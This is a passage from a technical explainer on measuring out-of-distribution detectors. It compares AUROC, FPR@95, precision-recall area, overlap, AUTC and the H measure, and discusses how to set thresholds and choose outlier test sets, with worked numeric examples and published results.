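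A random score has an average precision equal to the share of positive cases in the test, as *Metrics reloaded* (2022) notes. In the comparison by Rozumnyi and colleagues, where ID images greatly outnumbered outliers, a random score would get an AUPR-out of 1.3% and an AUPR-in of 98.7%, so a detector with an AUPR-in of 98% would do worse than guessing.

*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for programs that learn by trial and error, shows the same problem on a smaller scale. About 66.8% of the observations in its raw data count as OOD, so an uninformative detector would get a precision-recall area of about 0.668. The benchmark's main comparison balances the classes, which lowers this value to about 0.5. Even with balanced classes, *OOD-RL-Bench* recommends the AUROC as the principal measure and the precision-recall area as a secondary one.

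Many papers recommend the precision-recall area when the positive class is rare. *Metrics reloaded* gives a simulated case with an AUROC of 0.95 and an average precision of only 0.32. A user who must inspect every flagged input would want to know the second figure. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) accepts that precision may better reflect what matters in use, but argues that this does not make the precision-recall area better for comparing models in every case of class imbalance. A lower number is more informative only if it ranks the models in a more useful order.

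If one detector's ROC curve lies above another's everywhere, that detector has the larger area under both the ROC curve and the precision-recall curve. The two areas can rank the detectors differently only if their ROC curves cross. *Resolving power* (2023) explains that the precision-recall area then favors the detector that does better at low false-alarm rates. This preference is often sensible, but its strength depends on the ratio of outliers to familiar data in the test set. In detector benchmarks, that ratio usually reflects the sizes of the datasets someone happened to combine.

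Testers can avoid this by reporting the ROC curve and calculating precision for the ratio they expect in use. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) describes this conversion, which requires only the formula above.

### Overlap and the difference in means

The overlap coefficient is the area shared by the two score densities:

$$\text{overlap} = \int \min\big(f_{\text{ID}}(s),\, f_{\text{out}}(s)\big)\, ds$$

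Half of the overlap coefficient is the lowest error rate that any rule based on the score could achieve with equal numbers of in-distribution inputs and outliers. The best rule may flag several separate ranges of scores, which a single threshold can't do. Swapping the two groups' score distributions doesn't change the coefficient, so it doesn't show which group scores higher.

*Measuring Distribution Similarities Between Samples* notes that a smooth order-preserving rescaling of the scores leaves the true overlap unchanged. The rescaling can still change a KDE estimate of the overlap, because KDE smooths the scores on whichever scale the tester chose. Seven scores are too few for a usable estimate without strong assumptions about the shape of the curves.

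The standardised mean difference, also called Cohen's $d$, is the gap between the two means divided by a pooled standard deviation. For the seven scores it is 1.30. Unlike the AUROC, it depends on the distances between scores, and raising an outlier's score can lower it. If the outlier at 0.9 had scored 9 instead, the AUROC would stay at 0.875, but $d$ would fall to 0.98 because the extreme score increases the standard deviation by a larger factor than the gap.

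The usual pooled standard deviation also gives more weight to the larger group. Suppose the ID scores have a standard deviation of 1, the outlier scores have a standard deviation of 2, and the means are 3.16 apart. With equal numbers of ID and outlier inputs, $d$ is 2.00. With 100 ID inputs per outlier, it is 3.12.

### The measures on two normal curves

If both sets of scores follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, $d$ determines all the other measures except the precision-recall area, which also needs the ratio. The difference between a random outlier score and a random ID score is then also normal, which gives the AUROC:

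$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{out}} - \mu_{\text{ID}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{ID}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{out}}^2}}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the means and standard deviations, and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. The formula holds even if the standard deviations differ. If they are equal, the AUROC is $\Phi(d/\sqrt2)$ and the overlap is $2\Phi(-d/2)$.

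If ID and outlier scores are normally distributed with means of 0 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1 each, their density curves cross at 1, which is the best threshold for balanced accuracy. The threshold for FPR@95 is 1.645, because 95% of ID scores lie below it. The FPR@95 is the share of outliers below that threshold, which is $\Phi(1.645 - 2)$, or 36%.

| Measure | Value for two normal curves | Depends on the ratio of outliers to ID inputs | Changes under order-preserving rescaling |
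|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.921 | No | No |
| FPR@95 | 36% | No | No |
| Precision-recall area, outliers positive | 0.92 at 1:1, 0.27 at 1:100 | Yes | No |
| Best balanced accuracy | 0.841 | No | No |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance | 0.683 | No | No |
| Overlap coefficient | 0.317 | No | Its KDE estimate can |
| Standardised mean difference | 2 | Only if the spreads differ | Yes |

The same two curves have an AUROC of 0.921 and an overlap of 0.317, so one minus the AUROC (about 8%) does not measure how much the distributions overlap.

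The conversions are reliable only when their assumptions hold. Perugini, Calignano and Pastore (2026), in *Not normal*, simulated pairs of samples with different means, spreads and skewness. The overlap calculated from $d$ was biased when one group's standard deviation was five times the other's. An overlap estimated with a KDE remained accurate there but was less reliable when the two populations were identical, as expected, because two random samples from one population never produce exactly the same curve.

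### Why the AUROC does not determine FPR@95

Suppose the ID scores keep a standard deviation of 1 while the outliers' standard deviation changes. Moving the outlier mean can hold the AUROC at 0.921 throughout:

| Outlier standard deviation | Outlier mean | AUROC | FPR@95 | ID inputs flagged when catching 95% of outliers | Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.16 | 0.921 | 22% | 55% | 0.73 |
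| 1 | 2.00 | 0.921 | 36% | 36% | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 1.58 | 0.921 | 55% | 22% | 0.73 |

When the outliers are widely spread, many score far above the threshold of 1.645, so the detector misses few. When they are tightly packed around 1.58, the detector misses just over half because they score below the threshold. The two definitions of FPR95 rank these detectors in opposite orders, so a reader who assumed the wrong definition would pick the worst detector as the best.

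Some real results fit the equal-spread model closely. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN, the detector that adjusts pixel values before taking the softmax score, on a CIFAR-10 network. The table gives the AUROC and FPR@95 they measured on three outlier sets, and the FPR@95 that two normal curves of equal spread would have at the same AUROC.

| Outlier set | AUROC | Predicted FPR@95 | Measured FPR@95 |
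|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet (small photographs) | 99.11% | 4% | 4.30% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 97.89% | 11% | 11.40% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 89.90% | 44% | 50.92% |

The model can also rank detectors in the wrong order. For the texture images used by Liu and colleagues, it predicts an FPR@95 of 48% for softmax and 57% for energy, but the measured FPR@95 was lower for energy.

Without assumptions about the shape of the score distributions, the AUROC hardly limits FPR@95. Suppose 6% of ID images, perhaps badly lit ones, score above every outlier and the other 94% score below every outlier. The AUROC is then 94%. But a threshold that accepts 95% of the ID images must accept some of the high-scoring ones, so it also accepts every outlier, and FPR@95 is 100%. If only 4% of ID images scored above the outliers, the AUROC would be 96% and FPR@95 would be zero.

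FPR@95 does not determine the AUROC either. Sameni shows that a point on the curve with hit rate $h$ and false-alarm rate $a$ limits the AUROC to the range

$$h(1-a) \;\le\; \text{AUROC} \;\le\; h + (1-a) - h(1-a)$$

An FPR@95 of 36% means that $h = 0.64$ and $a = 0.05$. The AUROC can then be anywhere from 0.61 to 0.98, so it is useful to report both measures, and the full curve if there is room.

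### Low overlap with an AUROC of one half

Overlap and AUROC can also lead to different conclusions about separation, most clearly when the two groups differ in spread but not in average. Suppose both sets of scores are normally distributed with mean 0, with a standard deviation of 1 for ID inputs and 3 for outliers. By symmetry, a random outlier is as likely to score below a random ID input as above it, so the AUROC is 0.5. Yet the curves share only about 52% of their area, because outliers more often have very low or very high scores.

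A single cut-off can flag outliers at only one end of the score range. The best one, at 1.57, flags 30% of the outliers and 6% of the ID inputs, for a balanced accuracy of 0.62. Flagging scores below −1.57 as well doubles both rates, to 60% and 12%, and raises the balanced accuracy to 0.74. A tester could also use the distance from zero as a new score, which would raise the AUROC from 0.5 to 0.80.

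Some papers, including *Transformation models for ROC analysis* (2022), equate the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance with one minus the overlap. The two are equal if the densities cross once, as they do with equal spreads. In this example the densities cross twice, and the distance is 0.24 while one minus the overlap is 0.48.

Silva-Fortes, Amaral Turkman and Sousa (2012), in *Arrow plot*, found data of this kind when they compared the activity of 4,026 genes in 14 normal blood-cell samples and 20 lymphomas. For 20 of the genes, the AUROC was between 0.4 and 0.6 but the estimated overlap was below 0.5. One gene, *BCL7A*, had an AUROC of 0.477 and an overlap of 0.389. The estimated densities of these genes had more than one peak in at least one group, which could mean that the group contained distinct subtypes. With so few samples, some of the peaks may be due to chance, but a search based on AUROC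 alone would have missed all 20 genes.

The corresponding practice for detectors is to plot overlap and AUROC together and look at the score distributions wherever both are low. Low overlap with an AUROC near 0.5 suggests that the score contains information a single threshold can't use.

### The best attainable score

The slope of the ROC curve shows whether a score puts inputs in the best order. Over any small range of scores, the slope is the fraction of all outliers that fall in that range divided by the fraction of all ID inputs that do. This is called the likelihood ratio. Gneiting and Vogel prove that the curve is concave exactly when this ratio never falls as the score rises. Otherwise, some lower scores are stronger evidence of an outlier than some higher ones, as happens at the low end of the scale when the spreads are 1 and 3.

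The curve of the seven scores has such a dent, since it runs flat at 0.6 and rises again at 0.3. Treating 0.3 and 0.6 as a single tied score would remove the dent and raise the AUROC to 0.917. But with seven inputs, the dent could easily be due to chance, and using the labels of the test outliers to remove it would make the detector look better than it is.

This reasoning extends from scores to the inputs themselves. Let $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{ID}}(x)$ be the densities of outliers and ID inputs. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result from 1933, implies that the best attainable score is

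$$s^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{ID}}(x)}$$

A threshold on this ratio achieves the highest possible hit rate at every false-alarm rate. To see why, suppose a rule flags inputs whose ratio is 1 but accepts others whose ratio is 4. It could stop flagging a group with ratio 1 that contains 1% of ID inputs and 1% of outliers, and instead flag a group with ratio 4 that contains 1% of ID inputs and 4% of outliers. The false-alarm rate would stay the same and the hit rate would rise by 3 percentage points. Any rule that doesn't flag the highest ratios first can be improved this way.

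*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) applies the lemma to OOD detection. Since AUROC and FPR@95 depend on a score only through its ROC curve, the same ratio is best for both. Any disagreement between the two measures is therefore about how to rank imperfect detectors.

The ratio contains the density of the outliers, so the ideal detector changes with the outlier set. Consider three kinds of input and two outlier sets:

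| Kind of input | Share of ID inputs | Share of outlier set A | Ratio for A | Share of outlier set B | Ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind 1 | 60% | 10% | 0.17 | 10% | 0.17 |
| Kind 2 | 30% | 20% | 0.67 | 80% | 2.67 |
| Kind 3 | 10% | 70% | 7.00 | 10% | 1.00 |

The ideal detector for set A scores kind 3 highest and kind 2 next. The ideal detector for set B scores kind 2 highest. A's ideal detector has an AUROC of 0.845 on A and 0.725 on B, while B's has 0.655 on A and 0.775 on B. Neither could do better on its own set, because ID inputs and outliers include the same kinds of input. A low AUROC can therefore be due to the data as well as the detector.

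The lemma allows the ranking of existing detectors to stay the same when the outliers change. When Paplhám and colleagues ranked 14 methods on CIFAR-10 images, the rankings for near and far outliers had a correlation of 0.92. But a detector's rank sometimes does change, as the Mahalanobis score's did between house numbers and scenes.

An average over several outlier sets still depends on which sets are chosen. For a fixed detector and fixed ID data, the average AUROC equals the AUROC on an equally weighted mixture of the sets, and the same is true of FPR@95. In the example, the detector that is ideal for A has the higher average AUROC, 0.785 against 0.715, but it is the worse choice for outliers like those in B.

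## Choosing a threshold and settings without the test outliers

A detector in use has to accept or reject each input, so its developers need to set a threshold before they know which outliers it will receive. They need a single threshold for all outliers, because they can't adjust it for each kind, such as house numbers or textures. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues point out that benchmarks often treat each outlier set as a separate classification task, with its own threshold.

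FPR95 with outliers as the positive class and the best balanced accuracy both use the test outliers to set the threshold, so it can differ for each outlier set. FPR@95 as defined here takes its threshold from the ID scores alone, so it stays the same when the outliers change. The AUROC involves no threshold. A high AUROC means that good thresholds exist for the tested outlier set, but a developer still has to find one without seeing that set.

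### Setting the threshold on ID data

The simplest method is to decide what share of ID inputs the detector may flag and set the threshold to match. With 1,000 held-out ID scores and a limit of 5%, the threshold goes between the 950th and 951st scores in ascending order. This requires no outliers, but it controls only the false alarms, so the developer still doesn't know what share of outliers the detector will miss.

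Even the false-alarm rate is an estimate. When such a threshold is set from 1,000 scores, the true rate varies around 5% with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. With 100 scores, the standard deviation is about 2.2 points. These figures assume that later ID inputs resemble the sample and that the sample contains no outliers.

The ID examples must also be new to the whole system, as Khosla and Gangadharaiah (2022), in *Evaluating the Practical Utility of Confidence-score based Techniques*, found with requests to text assistants. In the customary set-up, the same ID validation examples serve both to tune the classifier and to choose the threshold. They compared this with a set-up that reserves a third of those examples for the threshold. Both set-ups also used validation outliers, so neither threshold came from ID data alone. These are their results for CLINC, a dataset with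 150 kinds of request and a group of requests that fit none of them, in percent:

| Score | Test AUROC, shared examples | Test AUROC, reserved examples | Test accuracy, shared examples | Test accuracy, reserved examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 96.5 | 96.7 | 90.1 | 90.9 |
| Energy | 97.0 | 97.1 | 90.6 | 91.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 97.6 | 97.6 | 83.7 | 92.1 |
| Cosine similarity | 97.4 | 97.4 | 52.3 | 91.8 |

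Accuracy here counts both naming the right kind of request and recognising requests that fit none. A better threshold raised the cosine score's accuracy from 52.3% to 91.8%, but comparing AUROCs would not have revealed this difference because the score ranked the test requests equally well in both set-ups.

Khosla and Gangadharaiah suggest that the classifier had slightly overfitted the examples used to tune it. Their plots fit this explanation, since many ordinary test requests had larger Mahalanobis distances than any ID validation request. A simpler cause probably also affected the cosine score. This score measures a request's similarity to the closest validation example, so each shared example matched itself perfectly. A threshold based on such matches will reject many ordinary requests that have no exact match.

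### Adding validation outliers

Developers can use validation outliers to estimate how often the detector will miss outliers at a given threshold. A common choice is the threshold at which the false-alarm rate on ID inputs equals the miss rate on the validation outliers. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the validation outliers resemble the ones the detector encounters later.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compared both ways of setting a threshold on two detectors for CIFAR-10, ODIN and SNGP. ODIN slightly changes the pixels before taking the softmax score. SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process) combines a network designed to preserve distances between inputs with an output layer that approximates a Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain far from its training data. The researchers took their validation outliers from CIFAR-100, a similar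 collection with 100 other classes, because its pictures look more like the training data than the test outliers do.

The table gives the percentage of outliers that each detector missed, with the AUROC for comparison.

| Detector and measure | ID images flagged | Tiny ImageNet | LSUN (scenes) | SVHN (house numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN, AUROC | – | 99.11 | 97.89 | 89.90 |
| ODIN, missed at the ID threshold | 5.00 | 4.30 | 11.40 | 50.92 |
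| ODIN, missed at the CIFAR-100 threshold | 19.56 | 0.46 | 1.88 | 17.00 |
| SNGP, AUROC | – | 97.38 | 99.09 | 99.06 |
| SNGP, missed at the ID threshold | 5.00 | 14.11 | 5.02 | 4.95 |
| SNGP, missed at the CIFAR-100 threshold | 16.22 | 3.19 | 0.89 | 0.77 |

On every outlier set, the AUROC ranks the detectors in the same order as their performance at the ID threshold, but it gives little idea of the size of the differences. ODIN's AUROC is about 9 points lower on house numbers than on Tiny ImageNet, but at that threshold ODIN misses about 12 times as many house numbers as Tiny ImageNet images. A detector with an AUROC close to 90% can still miss half of the outliers.

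The CIFAR-100 threshold catches more of every outlier set because it flags three to four times as many ID images. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the outliers. With this threshold, ODIN flags 14.6 percentage points more of the ID images and catches 33.9 points more of the house numbers, but only 3.8 points more of Tiny ImageNet, where it already caught nearly everything.

CIFAR-100 also gave pessimistic forecasts. The thresholds were set so that each detector missed the same share of CIFAR-100 as it flagged of the ID images, so a developer would have expected ODIN to miss 19.56% of other outliers and SNGP 16.22%. All six actual miss rates were lower. Forecasts based on easier outliers can be too optimistic. If the developer had used Tiny ImageNet for validation, ODIN's two error rates would have been equal at 4.71%. The threshold would have been slightly higher than the one that flags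 5% of ID images, so ODIN would have missed at least 50.9% of the house numbers, more than ten times the forecast.

It therefore seems sensible to choose validation outliers harder than the expected ones, and to treat the resulting miss rate as a rough guide. If only easy outliers are available, using the ID threshold at least avoids a misleading estimate of the miss rate.

These figures are weak evidence of which method is better in general, because ODIN used an existing network and SNGP used a newly trained one. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues say they did not intend to rank the two methods.

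### Averaging over every threshold: the AUTC

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also wanted a measure that gives higher scores to detectors that still work well when the threshold is poorly chosen. They argue that outliers in use will be more diverse than those in a test, so if a small change of threshold spoils a detector's results on one outlier set, the detector is unlikely to perform well in use.

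The area under the threshold curve, or AUTC, applies to scores between 0 and 1. It is the average of the areas under two curves, the false-alarm rate and the miss rate plotted against the threshold, so lower is better. It is 0 if all ID inputs score 0 and all outliers score 1, and 0.5 if the scores contain no information. It doesn't depend on the numbers of ID inputs and outliers.

The AUTC turns out to have a very simple formula. An ID input with a score of 0.3 triggers a false alarm at every threshold below 0.3, so it contributes 0.3 to the area under its curve. Averaging over ID inputs gives an area equal to the mean ID score, $\mu_{\text{ID}}$. An outlier with a score of 0.3 is a miss at every threshold from 0.3 to 1, and contributes 0.7. The area under the miss-rate curve is therefore one minus the mean outlier score, $\mu_{\text{out}}$. Together these give

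$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{\mu_{\text{ID}} + (1 - \mu_{\text{out}})}{2} = \frac{1 - (\mu_{\text{out}} - \mu_{\text{ID}})}{2}$$

The quantity is older than the name AUTC. In *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance* (2011), Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri noted that when thresholds are spread evenly over the scale, the expected loss depends on the mean score of each class.

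The AUTC equals the mean absolute error of the scores when the target is 0 for ID inputs and 1 for outliers, and both groups count equally. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012), in *A Unified View of Performance Metrics*, link this error to picking thresholds uniformly at random from the score scale, a method few people would choose deliberately.

Since the formula contains only the two means, the AUTC does not depend on how widely the scores spread around them. For example, suppose a "narrow" detector gives every ID input 0.4 and every outlier 0.6, while a "split" detector gives half of the ID inputs 0 and half 0.8, and half of the outliers 0.2 and half 1. Both detectors have a mean score of 0.4 on ID inputs and 0.6 on outliers, so both have an AUTC of 0.4.

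The narrow detector makes no errors at any threshold between 0.4 and 0.6, and its AUROC is 1. The split detector has an AUROC of 0.75, because outliers at 0.2 score below ID inputs at 0.8. Its best thresholds either flag half of the ID inputs or miss half of the outliers. A measure of separation should differ between these two detectors.

Rescaling the scores can make either detector look better:

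| Scores used | AUTC, narrow detector | AUTC, split detector |
|---|---|---|
| Original score $s$ | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| $s^3$ | 0.424 | 0.376 |
| $s^2/(s^2+(1-s)^2)$ | 0.308 | 0.471 |

Both formulas preserve the order of the scores, so the AUROCs stay at 1 and 0.75. Scores with no fixed limits, such as the energy and the Mahalanobis distance, must also first be rescaled to the range from 0 to 1. If the largest test score sets the upper limit, one extreme outlier can push all the other scores together and worsen the AUTC.

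AUTC and AUROC disagree in the published results for Tiny ImageNet. The two areas imply that ODIN's mean scores were 0.45 for ID images and 0.78 for outliers, while SNGP's were 0.03 and 0.50. The gap is wider for SNGP, so its AUTC is better, at 26.4% against 33.6%. But ODIN has the higher AUROC, and at 5% false alarms it misses 4.3% of the outliers, while SNGP misses 14.1%.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues observe that switching between the ID threshold and the CIFAR-100 threshold changed the miss rate most on the outlier sets with the worst AUTC, which were house numbers for ODIN and Tiny ImageNet for SNGP. Each detector also had its lowest AUROC on that set, so a reader could have picked out the same sets from AUROC.

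The paper that introduced the AUTC acknowledges that the metric rewards scores near 0 and 1, which is undesirable if the score should be a calibrated probability that an input is an outlier. The metric also gives false alarms and misses equal weight, so the paper recommends reporting the areas under the two error-rate curves separately or weighting them by severity. It also recommends reporting both error rates at a fixed threshold, and leaves open whether wider separation leads to more robust detection. A plot of the two error rates against the threshold seems more useful than the area under the curves, since a developer can see what would happen if a proposed threshold were slightly wrong.

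### Tuning on one outlier set and testing on another

Detectors often have other settings besides the threshold. ODIN also needs a temperature, the constant that divides the logits, and a size for the small change it makes to the input pixels. A tester who chooses these settings using the test outliers will overestimate how well the detector handles outliers it wasn't tuned on.

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, measured the size of this effect with a procedure called OD-test, which uses three datasets:

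1. Train the classifier, or whatever model the detector requires, on the ID training data.
2. Choose the threshold and other settings that best separate held-out ID data from one set of validation outliers.
3. Measure accuracy on new ID data and a different outlier set, with equal numbers of each.
4. Repeat for every usable combination and average the results.

The OD-test study used seven image collections, ranging from small grey digits to colour photographs 96 pixels wide, and added two kinds of random noise as outliers. Six of the collections served as ID data. The conventional evaluation, which tunes and tests on the same kind of outliers, gave 46 pairs of datasets. OD-test gave 308 triplets, because each pair could be tested against six or seven other outlier sets.

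The clearest result came from an ordinary classifier trained to separate the ID data from the validation outliers. Its accuracy was almost perfect on new examples from the same two datasets, but averaged only 68% on a third dataset, where guessing would give 50%. In the conventional evaluation this classifier is an oracle, because it has learned from the same distribution as the test outliers. Its near-perfect accuracy there shows that the two datasets are easy to tell apart, but is almost no evidence of how well it detects new kinds of outlier.

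Detectors with more adjustable parts generally lost more accuracy when the outliers changed. Thresholding the softmax score requires choosing only one number, so it is less able to overfit the validation outliers. ODIN did best on the larger and more varied images, but Shafaei and colleagues report that all methods averaged only 60% to 78% accuracy there. Simple rules were competitive on small images. A rule based on the pixel-by-pixel distance to the nearest training image beat the softmax threshold on average in both evaluations.

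However, a detector can have low accuracy in OD-test either because it ranks the new outliers poorly or because it ranks them well but its threshold is in the wrong place. The averages combine both kinds of failure. They also include validation sets that a careful developer would avoid, such as random noise, which may be so easy to separate from photographs that a wide range of thresholds works equally well. Shafaei and colleagues advise using the most varied validation outliers available. The figures are therefore good evidence against tuning and testing on the same outliers, but they probably understate what a well-chosen validation set could achieve.

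Recent comparisons such as the one by Rozumnyi and colleagues report FPR@95, which avoids tuning the threshold on outliers, but any other settings still have to be chosen. In work on text assistants, Khosla and Gangadharaiah describe choosing the threshold with validation outliers as established practice, and complain that papers on distance scores seldom explain how they would choose one. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold with either ID data or separate validation outliers, then keeping it fixed for every test set. A paper that uses validation outliers should also name them, so readers can judge how closely they resemble the test outliers.

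### Rare outliers and unequal costs

A threshold that works as planned can still produce mostly false alarms when outliers are rare. For the two normal curves with an AUROC of 0.921, the detector catches 64% of outliers while flagging 5% of ID inputs. If 1% of the inputs in use are outliers, then 10,000 inputs include 100 outliers, and the detector catches 64 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495 inputs. Only 64 of the 559 alarms, or about 11%, are correct.

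A better detector would not help much at this false-alarm rate. Even if it caught all 100 outliers, only 17% of its 595 alarms would be correct. A higher threshold would raise that percentage, but the detector would miss more outliers. For half of the alarms to be correct, the threshold on these curves would have to rise from 1.645 to about 2.9, where the detector catches only 18% of the outliers.

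Whether 495 false alarms are too many depends on how harmful a false alarm is compared with a miss. If they are equally harmful, using the detector at the 5% threshold is worse than having no detector, because it makes 531 errors per 10,000 inputs (495 false alarms and 36 misses), compared with 100 misses without it. The detector is better than none at this threshold only if a miss is more than about eight times as harmful as a false alarm.

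To find the threshold with the lowest expected cost, let $\pi$ be the share of inputs that are outliers, $C_{\text{FA}}$ the cost of a false alarm and $C_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of a miss. Flagging an input is worthwhile when

$$\frac{f_{\text{out}}(s)}{f_{\text{ID}}(s)} > \frac{(1-\pi)\,C_{\text{FA}}}{\pi\,C_{\text{miss}}}$$

The left side is the likelihood ratio of the score. With 1% outliers and the same two normal curves, the best thresholds are as follows.

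| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | Best threshold | Outliers caught | ID inputs flagged | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.30 | 10% | 0.05% | 67% |
| 27 | 1.65 | 64% | 5% | 11% |
| 99 | 1.00 | 84% | 16% | 5% |

The conventional 5% threshold is ideal here only if a miss is about 27 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio may be about right for some systems, but the convention didn't come from weighing misses against false alarms.

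Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021), in *Notes on the H‐measure of classifier performance*, argue that mistakes about the rarer class usually do more harm, as with fraudulent bank transactions. There would be little reason to look for a few rare cases if missing each one did very little harm. Developers rarely know exactly how much harm each kind of mistake does, and they can't calculate the likelihood ratio without knowing how future outliers will score. They can still work out the consequences of a proposed threshold for several plausible outlier rates and levels of harm.

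### Whether the AUROC weighs errors consistently

People often report the AUROC when they don't know how to weigh false alarms against missed outliers, because it seems to avoid that choice. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, argues that using the AUROC amounts to weighing the two kinds of error differently for each classifier. His argument applies directly to detectors, because they sort inputs into two classes.

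Hand first considers a user who will know the costs before choosing a threshold and will choose the one with the lowest loss. The tester doesn't yet know the costs, so they take a weighted average of this minimum loss over possible cost ratios. For a smooth, concave ROC curve, one set of weights gives an average loss of $2\pi(1-\pi)(1-\text{AUROC})$, so ranking detectors by AUROC is the same as ranking them by average loss. The tester can draw a cost ratio with these weights by picking a random input from the pooled test data and taking the ratio for which that input's score would be the best threshold.

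These weights depend on the detector's own scores, but how bad it is to miss an outlier depends on the application and should be the same whichever detector misses it. Hand compares this to measuring people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the person. For example, suppose there are equal numbers of ID inputs and outliers, and both detectors' scores are normally distributed within each group with a standard deviation of 1. The two groups' means are 2 apart for the stronger detector and 1 apart for the weaker one. Cases where neither error is more than three times as bad as the other then get 27% of the AUROC's weight for the stronger detector and 67% for the weaker one.

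His alternative, the H measure, uses the same distribution of misclassification costs for every classifier. It is the fraction by which a classifier reduces the average minimum loss relative to one with uninformative scores. Ideally the user supplies the cost distribution, but Hand and Anagnostopoulos recommend a default that peaks where the cost of misclassifying an example is inversely proportional to the size of its class. With 1% outliers, a miss at that peak counts 99 times as much as a false alarm.

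Flach and colleagues replied that the inconsistency comes from assuming that users always find the best threshold. Some won't know how, and the best threshold on validation data may not be the best one later. They instead draw the cost ratio at random and independently set the threshold at the score of a random input. When both classes count equally, the expected loss is

$$\frac14 + \frac{1-\text{AUROC}}{2}$$

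This formula uses the same rule for every classifier, so the AUROC is consistent under it. The loss is the average of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate over these random thresholds. The AUTC is the same average, but with thresholds spread evenly over the score scale instead of over the inputs. This is why rescaling the scores affects the AUTC but not the AUROC. Even a perfect detector has an expected loss of 1/4 under the formula, because many of the random thresholds are bad.

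Hernández-Orallo and colleagues extended the reply by showing that the better model can depend on how the user sets the threshold. They compared two classifiers over a uniform range of cost ratios. The naive Bayes model, a simple probabilistic classifier, had an AUROC of 0.791, and the decision tree had 0.671.

| How the user sets the threshold | Expected loss, naive Bayes | Expected loss, decision tree |
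|---|---|---|
| Always at 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| At the score equal to the cost proportion | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| So that the share of positive predictions equals the cost proportion | 0.188 | 0.248 |

The cost proportion is the cost of one type of error divided by the sum of the costs of both types. The model with the higher AUROC has the lower loss only when the user sets the threshold by the share of positive predictions, which depends only on how the model ranks the examples. It does much worse when the user relies on the score values themselves.

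Hand and Anagnostopoulos accept that the reply is mathematically correct, but question its assumptions. They argue that a user who ignores costs when setting a threshold could do better with one well-chosen value than with random ones. They also object to giving every rank an equal chance of being the threshold. Their example is screening for a disease that affects one person in two million, where no one would want to flag 90% of the population.

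Both sides agree that the AUROC is a consistent measure of ranking, so Hand's objection doesn't affect its use for that purpose. They disagree about whether it also measures the losses a user should expect. For OOD detection, the reply's objection to the H measure is strong, because finding the best threshold for each cost ratio requires knowing how the outliers will score. Hand and Anagnostopoulos's point about rarity is equally strong.

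When two detectors are compared at the same false-alarm rate, chosen in advance, the one that misses fewer outliers is the better choice at that rate, however serious a miss is and however rare outliers are. ODIN and SNGP, for example, both wrongly flag 5% of CIFAR-10 images at their ID thresholds. On a mixture of Tiny ImageNet pictures and house numbers, ODIN would miss fewer outliers than SNGP only if Tiny ImageNet made up more than about 82% of the mixture.

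## Choosing the outliers to test on

Whether ODIN or SNGP was the better detector depended on how many of the outliers were house numbers. Every separation figure is specific to a pair of datasets, the ID data and the outlier set, and replacing either can change the figure greatly.

A comparison from September 2026 shows how large the change can be. Rozumnyi and colleagues used EVA02-L, the most accurate of their eight classifiers trained on ImageNet labels, to test 21 detectors on 14 existing outlier sets and a new one, Fi-ImageNet-1k. The table gives the best result that any detector achieved on some of these sets, in percent.

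| Outlier set | Lowest FPR@95 | Detector | Highest AUROC | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2 | ViM | 99.8 | ViM |
| OpenImage-O (varied photographs) | 5.8 | Mahalanobis++ | 98.8 | Mahalanobis++ |
| NINCO (64 hand-checked classes) | 16.9 | Mahalanobis++ | 96.7 | Mahalanobis++ |
| ImageNet-O | 18.0 | Mahalanobis++ | 95.8 | Mahalanobis++ |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8 | NECO | 96.2 | NECO |
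| Textures | 21.2 | Mahalanobis++ | 94.1 | Mahalanobis++ |
| Places (scenes) | 25.3 | NNGuide | 94.6 | ViM |
| SSB-hard | 33.1 | ViM | 92.7 | ViM |
| IN1k-OOD | 48.2 | NAC | 83.3 | GEN |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0 | Mahalanobis++ | 84.2 | Relative Mahalanobis++ |

Mahalanobis++ scales every feature vector to length 1 before computing the Mahalanobis score. ViM and NNGuide combine the feature vector with the logits, GEN uses only the logits, and NECO and NAC use the network's internal features.

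Every row uses the same classifier, ID images and list of detectors, yet the share of outliers that the best detector accepts ranges from 1.2% to 65.0%. Across all 15 sets, Mahalanobis++ has the lowest FPR@95 on seven, and six other detectors each have the lowest on at least one. Some of the older sets also contain objects from ImageNet's own classes, which raises the error rates measured on those sets.

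The two measures don't agree on which set is hardest. IN1k-OOD has a slightly lower AUROC than Fi-ImageNet-1k but a much lower FPR@95.

Picking the best detector for each set requires access to the test outliers, so these figures are better than a user could expect from one detector chosen in advance. Picking detectors this way also affects the gaps between sets. Fi-ImageNet-1k is 16.8 points harder than IN1k-OOD in the table, but only 12.0 points harder than the hardest older set when relative Mahalanobis++ is used on every set.

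### Outliers from inside ImageNet

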